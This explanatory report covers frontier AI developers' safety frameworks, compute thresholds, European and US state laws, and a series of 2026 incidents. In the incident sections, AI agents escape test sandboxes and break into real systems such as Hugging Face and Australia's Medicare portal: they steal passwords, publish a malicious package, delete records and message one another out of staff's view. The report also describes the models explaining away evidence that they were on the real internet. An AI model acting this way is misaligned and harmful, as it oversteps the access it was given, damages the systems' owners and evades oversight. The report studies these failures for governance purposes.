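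Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had on each criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best existing practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
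| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score without inventing any new practices. The gap is largest in governance, where companies can copy ordinary practices, such as internal audits, from older industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

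Stelling and colleagues found that even the best existing practice would score only 39% for analysing risks and setting limits. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, because companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Some revisions had also weakened commitments without a clear explanation, and several companies measured risk relative to competitors.

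The scores measure what companies wrote down, not how safe they are or how likely a disaster is, and a company might do more or less than its document promises. The study recorded whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit whose staff had also developed the approach behind the criteria, so different criteria might produce a different ranking. AI risk management is much younger than aviation's, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. Their finding that companies lag behind one another's best practice is less open to this objection, because it does not depend on comparing them with the nuclear industry.

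The weak scores on governance matter because somebody has to apply the thresholds. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An independent risk officer or auditor could have confirmed for outsiders whether the team still existed.

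### Upward, downward or only in wording

Barkett and colleagues suggested that a developer whose standards are drifting will mostly loosen them, and will do so after competitive events. The main revisions do not fit that description neatly:

| Revision | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research | Doubles the maximum time between regular tests to six months, and no longer raises safeguards automatically when a model can copy itself and survive on its own |
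| Anthropic, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No longer promises to define tests for the next level in advance |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Covers models that might act against the company from inside | Drops persuasion and adds the clause about rivals |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No major addition | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Arguably the cyber threshold, which now requires added severe harm |
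| Anthropic, February 2026 | Adds regular risk reports | Removes the pledge to pause and the cyber category |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Adds lower levels to track and a higher security standard | No clear loosening |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must disclose when it removes material from public reports | Narrows the AI-research threshold |

The May 2025 change has the most suspicious timing, because it took effect eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4 and had to meet its ASL-3 standard. Anthropic justified the change with an assessment of the danger. It expected a weapons disaster to involve many people using a model without safeguards, and thought a widely shared method of bypassing the filters was a more likely cause than theft by an employee. That may be correct, but the timing gives people reason to doubt it.

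The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the clearest example of tightening. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk judged it an improvement overall but criticized its thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

The thresholds have converged mainly in wording. The companies worry about the same dangers and describe them in similar terms, especially in biology, but nobody has shown that a model would get the same rating under each company's tests. One of the three leading companies has no cyber threshold.

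Safeguards have become stricter as models have become more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI now usually apply filters, monitoring and vetted access to their models' riskiest capabilities, and they share some of the analysis behind these safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes the company's work with other developers, through the Frontier Model Forum, on a common understanding of how criminals might misuse models. The remaining risk may not have fallen, however, because the models can also do more.

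Developers' promises to stop, by contrast, have become weaker and more alike. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. OpenAI added its clause about rivals two months later, and Anthropic made its promises more conditional in 2026. Each company can defend its exception, but together the exceptions make a threshold most likely to fail when a company reaches it with a less careful rival close behind.

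In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, the company said it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). At the start of December it proposed capability thresholds that all developers would share (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)).

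## Laws adopt the developers' thresholds, 2023 to 2026

The first legal thresholds for frontier AI were based on training compute. On 30 October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic published its first policy, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the US government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a threshold of 10^25 operations.

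These numbers determine only which models a law covers. Lawmakers in Europe and California mostly let developers decide how dangerous a covered model may be.

### Why lawmakers counted operations

In 2023 there were few reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, whereas a developer could estimate compute in advance from two numbers that it had to choose anyway:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

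Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the American one in about 116. Few organizations can pay for that many chips, so a compute threshold excludes universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

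The American threshold was higher than the compute used to train any model known at the time, so it would apply only to later models. The European threshold was low enough to cover the most capable existing models. Biden's order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Such models might be dangerous at a much smaller size.

Crossing the European threshold has heavier consequences. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

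### What the count misses

Better algorithms weaken any compute threshold by reducing the number of operations needed to match a given model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) estimated these gains at around 400% per year. If that means each operation achieves five times as much every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the European threshold.

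Something like this happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. By the formula above, training R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Ball notes that many thresholds written before such "reasoning" models appeared would not have covered them, although they were plainly at the frontier.

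Reasoning models also do more of their computing after training, when someone uses them. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so a cyberattack attempt that used 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's tests, would take about 2 × 10^19 operations. That is about 1/500,000 of the European threshold, yet AISI's scores were still rising at that limit. Adding these operations to the training total would barely change it, so lawmakers who wanted to account for computing during use would need a different measure.

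The threshold also becomes too broad as chips get cheaper, because smaller companies eventually cross it with models that are no longer remarkable. Ball would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models. California's 2025 law, SB 53, uses parts of both approaches. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, as FPF's *California's SB 53* points out, counts the compute for later fine-tuning as well as the original training. But it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law does not cover a rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations, however capable those models are.

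*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, calls thresholds like these imperfect but necessary. It advises lawmakers to plan to replace the measure itself as well as update the number. That seems right for a rule about who must report. Compute would be a poor basis for deciding which models are safe enough to release, and neither Europe nor California uses it for that.

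### Europe asks developers to justify their limits

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not set how much risk may remain. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

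That chapter divides the decision about a model into these steps:

1. The developer examines four dangers that the code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others.
2. For each of the four, the developer defines measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. At least one must be a level that the model has not reached.
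3. The developer explains how it will use those levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is adequate. It must allow a safety margin.
4. It develops, releases or uses the model only if it finds the risk acceptable by its own criteria.
5. It sends its framework and a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office.

The developer therefore sets both the capability threshold and the acceptable risk. These steps closely follow the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing, but the code also requires the developer to justify the limit to a regulator and, in most cases, to have outside evaluators test the model. Many of the companies' own frameworks did not require outside testing.

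The Commission can reject a company's justification for its chosen limit. It can run its own tests, demand further safeguards, order the company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it would have to argue that the company's limit left too much risk, without a published European threshold to cite. It might win that argument in an obvious case, but in a close one it would be asking a court to prefer its estimate to that of the company that built the model.

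### California's definition of catastrophe

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. A developer covered by all of them must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

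The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". The developer's work on a model, or anybody's use of it, must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

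- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

FPF's summary presents the casualty figures and these acts as if either were enough alone, but the law requires both. A model that steals $10,000 on its own does not meet the definition. Neither would a model that helped criminals steal $2,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds, although the total would be $2 billion. Car crashes had the same disadvantage when Congress considered them in the 1960s, because each one killed only a few people.

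The figures of 50 people and $1 billion specify how severe a disaster must be but not how probable it may be, so they are not a risk threshold. If one developer accepts a one in 100 chance per year of a disaster on this scale and another accepts one in a million, SB 53 allows both, provided they describe how they manage the risk.

### A penalty for breaking one's own rules

The law also requires the developer's framework to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for recognizing dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. The state does not have to approve the framework, but the developer must follow it once it is published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

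An example with invented numbers shows what this means. Two developers have models that each score 40% on the same test of planning a biological attack, and both release them without filters:

| Developer | Score at which its own framework requires filters | Has it broken SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | Yes |
| B | 60% | No |
| A, if it had first raised its threshold | 60% | No |

The danger to the public is the same in every row, but Developer A faces a penalty because it promised more. It could have avoided the penalty by changing its framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in those published reasons.

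The two regimes assign the main decisions like this:

| Decision | European code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers count | The code names four, and the developer looks for others | The legislature |
| Where the capability threshold lies | The developer | The developer |
| How much risk is acceptable | The developer, but the Commission can object | The developer |
| Who must test besides the developer | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Nobody |
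| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $600 million, while a single Californian penalty would be about $1 million. The publicity might cost the company more than the fine, especially if its customers are banks or hospitals.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That standard was shared but vague, and a court could have applied it to a company regardless of what the company's own framework permitted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition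 and rewrite the bill along the lines of SB 53.

The final law still goes further than California's in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. The law takes effect in January 2027.

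Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit of developers' compliance, starting in 2028, according to a summary of a blog post by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test its framework required, which outsiders can seldom see. But the audit checks only whether a company met its obligations, so a company can pass by following a framework whose threshold is too high.

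Other states copied less. Tam describes Connecticut's law as narrower, covering internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill with California's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

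States copy one another's definitions, which saves developers from working out several different scopes. Massachusetts and Ohio did the same for boiler makers before 1915, but their rules specified how strong a boiler had to be. The states with frontier AI laws now agree fairly closely on who must publish a threshold, but no state has specified what the threshold should be.

### Certificates from private bodies

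One way to strengthen the check without building a large government agency is to license private inspectors. In Ball's proposal, which he made before he joined OpenAI, the process would work like this:

1. The government authorizes several private bodies and oversees them.
2. A developer chooses one of these bodies and volunteers for its supervision.
3. The body certifies the developer if it meets a heightened standard of care.
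4. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model cannot sue the developer for damages.

Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing private bodies could try different methods. These bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they exchanged it directly. Developers would have a reason to join voluntarily because they want protection from lawsuits.

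The arrangement depends on what the private bodies lose if they are too lenient. Unlike the insurers who inspected factory boilers, Ball's certifiers would not pay for a disaster, and developers could choose among them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, and a government willing to withdraw a careless body's authorization might prevent this. The protection from lawsuits is harder to justify to victims. If a criminal used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find.

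California passed two laws on private auditing of AI systems in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Governor Newsom ordered agencies to implement both quickly, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

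These laws could give the state competent inspectors, but inspectors need standards to apply. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association of technology companies, argued that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures and by which standards. Fiefia was more worried about auditors whom companies choose and pay (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Their concerns are compatible, and both problems undermined the steamboat inspections of 1838.

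### The case for gathering evidence first

California had considered a tougher law, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Critics had attacked it for creating new liability for harm and for requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, according to a Carnegie Endowment explainer (2025). Newsom then asked three scholars for advice, and their working group recommended a "trust but verify" approach in its June 2025 report.

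Bommasani and colleagues reason that if the legislature fixed a safety threshold now, it would be guessing, because developers hold most of the information about their models and publish it unevenly. Early rules can also be hard to undo. They therefore recommend that the state start by requiring companies to disclose their practices, protecting employees and outside researchers who report problems, and collecting reports of harm. Officials can then check the companies' claims and make stricter rules as they learn more. The working group counted experiments, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, so the state would not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

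In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, in which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others defend the same approach after a year of SB 53. They describe an evidence dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing information for later laws. They do not think the law is sufficient, and they want California to get better at testing models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

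This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse. The history of radiation protection also offers some support, since the radium limit of 1941, which was based on better evidence, long outlasted Mutscheller's X-ray limit of 1924. But radium injured people slowly and a few at a time, so physicians could learn from each case. Learning from incidents is a much less attractive policy if the first serious one might kill thousands of people.

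One of the Carnegie report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, and another to the state office that receives SB 53 reports. Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses all of this. People who move between companies and government may trust both more easily than others do, though these moves do not make the report's argument wrong.

### Whether the laws fix weak limits in place

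ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its own framework. Officials have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. If so, the law may rely on private thresholds partly because the industry would accept them, and not only as a way to gather evidence.

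Such laws may also make the thresholds themselves worse. A precise and demanding promise exposes a company to much more legal risk than a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards", so lawyers will tend to prefer the vaguer wording. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the published frameworks suggest that the law began by enforcing documents that were already weak. Less than two months after the law came into force, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, though the timing alone does not show that the law influenced the decision.

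The laws also require every large developer above the compute threshold to have a framework, including companies that would rather not. A developer that drops a safeguard must publish the change and explain it. Boards that might have ignored a voluntary policy under pressure from a rival now have a legal reason to follow it. These requirements help counter normalisation of deviance, but they do little about a rule that was too loose to begin with.

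Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that early choices shape what comes later. A law that defers to companies can have this effect as easily as a strict one, since companies build teams, contracts and products around the limits they have chosen and will resist replacing them. The argument for gathering evidence first is therefore convincing only if the state then acts on the evidence. In November 2026 Newsom proposed that California set baseline standards for all developers, which suggests it may. Random Lengths News connects his proposals with dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests, so it is unclear how much SB 53's own reports contributed.

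### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission has been able to fine frontier developers since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties took effect. It does not seem to have fined any of them in the first four months. The lack of fines is weak evidence of compliance, because European cases are slow. The Commission took almost two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, to fine the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

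California acted sooner, but mainly with older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and at the end of September his office announced a demand for information from the company (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, and the front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

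The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The choice of laws still suggests limits in SB 53. Unfair competition law can cover a deceptive statement or any unlawful business practice, and nuisance law can cover conduct that endangers the public, so the attorney general does not have to show that OpenAI broke one of its own thresholds. A judge can also order the company to change how it works, which may matter more than a $1 million penalty. If the suit succeeds, a court could describe adequate safeguards for testing before any legislature does.

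### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress could pass a law that overrides all of these state laws, which lawyers call *pre-emption*, but it had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, through an executive order in December 2025. The order created a task force to challenge the laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous.

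In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's reply that the agency has no authority to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law either, though it can make one expensive to keep. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court ruled on xAI's and the Justice Department's lawsuits against the original.

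Proposals in the House have become less restrictive of the states. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main contents of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

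On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline for a federal law that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin reported that people in Washington considered pre-emption practically impossible before the new Congress met in January, and thought the courts were a greater danger to state laws. At the December panel, Fiefia and EPIC's director Alan Butler both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

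Companies would still prefer one national rule, and Schruers argues that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most. With a federal minimum, developers would also have to follow any stricter state laws. It may also be hard to tell which laws are stricter. A state might require incident reports within 72 hours but no audit, while the federal law required a yearly audit and allowed 15 days for reports. Trahan had not yet published the text that would specify whether to compare such laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

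## Incidents in 2026 expose unclear responsibility

The Hugging Face breach, over which California is suing OpenAI, was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents entered real computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that uses software tools and works through many steps without a person directing each one. None of the companies reported physical injuries. Developers, a testing firm, software suppliers and the owners of the systems all played some part, and often no rule determined which of them should have prevented the damage.

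### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the models off the internet, and switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage.

From 8 July, agents got onto the internet and looked for the answers to their tests, guessing that Hugging Face might hold them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other companies.

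OpenAI had several warnings before this:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a cyber test and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, another alarm led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI shut the server down and added protections.
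- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI wrote that the people leading its incident response had not realised the agents were communicating, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Staff who expect a hacking test to set off alarms may stop treating alarms as warnings. The decision of 27 June resembles this kind of normalisation of deviance, although a single decision is weak evidence of a habit.

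Hugging Face itself detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day.

OpenAI then let METR and the research group Redwood Research investigate. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were involved in the unauthorized exchange of messages. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to the full report (reposted by beSpacific, 2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators stated that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Unlike aviation accident investigators, who can demand records by law, METR and Redwood saw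 what OpenAI agreed to show them. METR has since called for companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

### One testing firm and several developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. All three incidents happened in environments run by Irregular, a firm that tests models for developers before release. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, and neither company had noticed.

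In the first incident, Irregular invented a company for Claude to attack, but the name matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose passwords Claude stole and used. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

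Six of the 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a rate below one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations and notes that problems usually appeared only after hundreds of steps. This helps explain why nobody noticed them. But testers run thousands of simulations before a single release, and 100,000 runs would produce ten attacks on average at a rate of one in 10,000.

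Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that claim after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and would risk harm to finish a task. When Anthropic re-created a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, and reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

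This correction affects how much blame Irregular deserves. Either a sealed test environment or a model careful enough to stop when it found itself on the internet might have prevented the incidents, so both companies' omissions mattered by Dennis Thompson's test for the problem of many hands. Irregular accepted that it had chosen the company name through human error, and promised a clearer process for agreeing on test setups with customers. Security experts quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* thought Irregular had left key questions unanswered, and the company did not say in its account how many incidents there had been.

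Meta and OpenAI used the same tester as Anthropic, Irregular, and each disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during the firm's tests. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular attributed Meta's incident to the same problem that Anthropic had reported a week earlier.

AISI, a government body, had a similar problem. On 4 August, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during an AISI test. AISI had given the model internet access deliberately, whereas Irregular and Anthropic had provided access by accident.

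### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages released to parliament. The break-in took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public.

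Services Australia saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took five days to confirm the flaw was real. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The agency was slow too, but nearly three months had already passed since the break-in.

### Missing duties and unmet ones

The main cases compare like this:

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents | Medicare portal |
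|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the model | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who ran the test or training | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | OpenAI |
| Who set up the environment | OpenAI, partly with software from the supplier JFrog | Irregular | OpenAI |
| Who owned the affected systems | Hugging Face, and customers of two other companies | Three unnamed organizations | Services Australia |
| Who found out first | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
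| When the developer told the owner | 20 July | From 27 July, though it had not reached one of them by 30 July | 10 September |
| What the companies accepted | OpenAI acknowledged missed signals | Anthropic approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and Irregular admitted the naming error | OpenAI apologized |

Anthropic's wording is generous, but it is a promise about repairs. It does not admit that the company would owe anyone money.

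Some of the failures happened because nobody had a clear duty. Companies in Australia could decide whether to disclose an incident like the Medicare one, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports. OpenAI also did not disclose that agents had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. California's SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents, but mostly those involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. No general rule determined whether a developer or its tester had to check that a test was cut off from the internet.

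In other cases, somebody had taken on the duty but did not fulfil it. OpenAI had alarms and staff to answer them. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only defence, and had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Its security work that spring had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. Services Australia was responsible for securing its own website.

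### Harm before release

Most of the developers' thresholds determine when a model may be released and with which safeguards. The agents did this damage during testing and training, when the developers had deliberately switched those safeguards off. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's first three incidents.

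OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, so a release threshold could not have helped. OpenAI's Critical level does require safeguards during development, but no model had that rating until September.

Developers need to test a model without safeguards to find out whether it has crossed a threshold. Testing less would leave them knowing less about what they are releasing, so it would be better to set separate requirements for testing, such as the protections a laboratory must have before anyone runs a model that might be able to break out. Biosafety levels, which inspired Anthropic's first policy, similarly apply to the laboratory whether or not a germ is ever meant to leave it.

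### How courts would divide the loss

A victim in the United States could use three main kinds of law, and each suits these incidents differently.

**Negligence** makes a party pay if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A party is careless if it skips a precaution for which:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

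Checking a test environment for an open internet connection takes little effort, so the comparison counts against both Anthropic and Irregular. OpenAI's position looks weaker still, because after 5 July it knew that its agents had seized a server. But many American courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and much of the cost of a break-in is staff time. The system owner's carelessness can also reduce the damages it recovers, and Irregular wrote that the real company its models attacked lacked several common security practices.

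Suppose a court finds that an owner lost $2 million and holds the developer 60% responsible, the tester 25% and the owner 15%. The developer owes $1.2 million, the tester owes $500,000, and the owner bears the remaining $300,000. If the tester cannot pay, some American states would make the developer cover the tester's share, and others would leave the owner without that money.

**Product liability** makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product, sometimes even if the seller was careful. It fits poorly here because OpenAI had not sold the prototype to anyone. It would matter more if a released model did the same thing while working for a customer, though American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The European Union's new rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, count software as a product, but only individuals can claim under them, so a company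 like Hugging Face could not.

A contract lets the parties decide in advance who checks what and who pays. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, a test must have no internet access, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, tell the model which systems are off limits, and watch the runs as they happen. Such terms can settle a dispute between Anthropic and Irregular, but they do not bind outsiders, such as the company that shared a name with Irregular's fictional target.

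### Why industry custom matters

When there is no official standard, courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing it with others in its industry, which could excuse almost everyone if the whole industry is lax. In spring 2026, a developer could have argued that reviewing a sample of tests afterwards was normal practice.

American judges do not have to accept this argument. In the 1932 case *The T. J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

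Industry custom still makes a case easier or harder to win. Now that Anthropic has published its rules for testers, a developer that ignores them will find it harder to claim that they are impractical. One company's private threshold could therefore become a legal expectation for others, even if no legislature adopts it. American courts generally do not let a victim use a company's later improvements to prove that it had been careless, so developers have less reason to hide what they fix.

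### Liability as a substitute for thresholds

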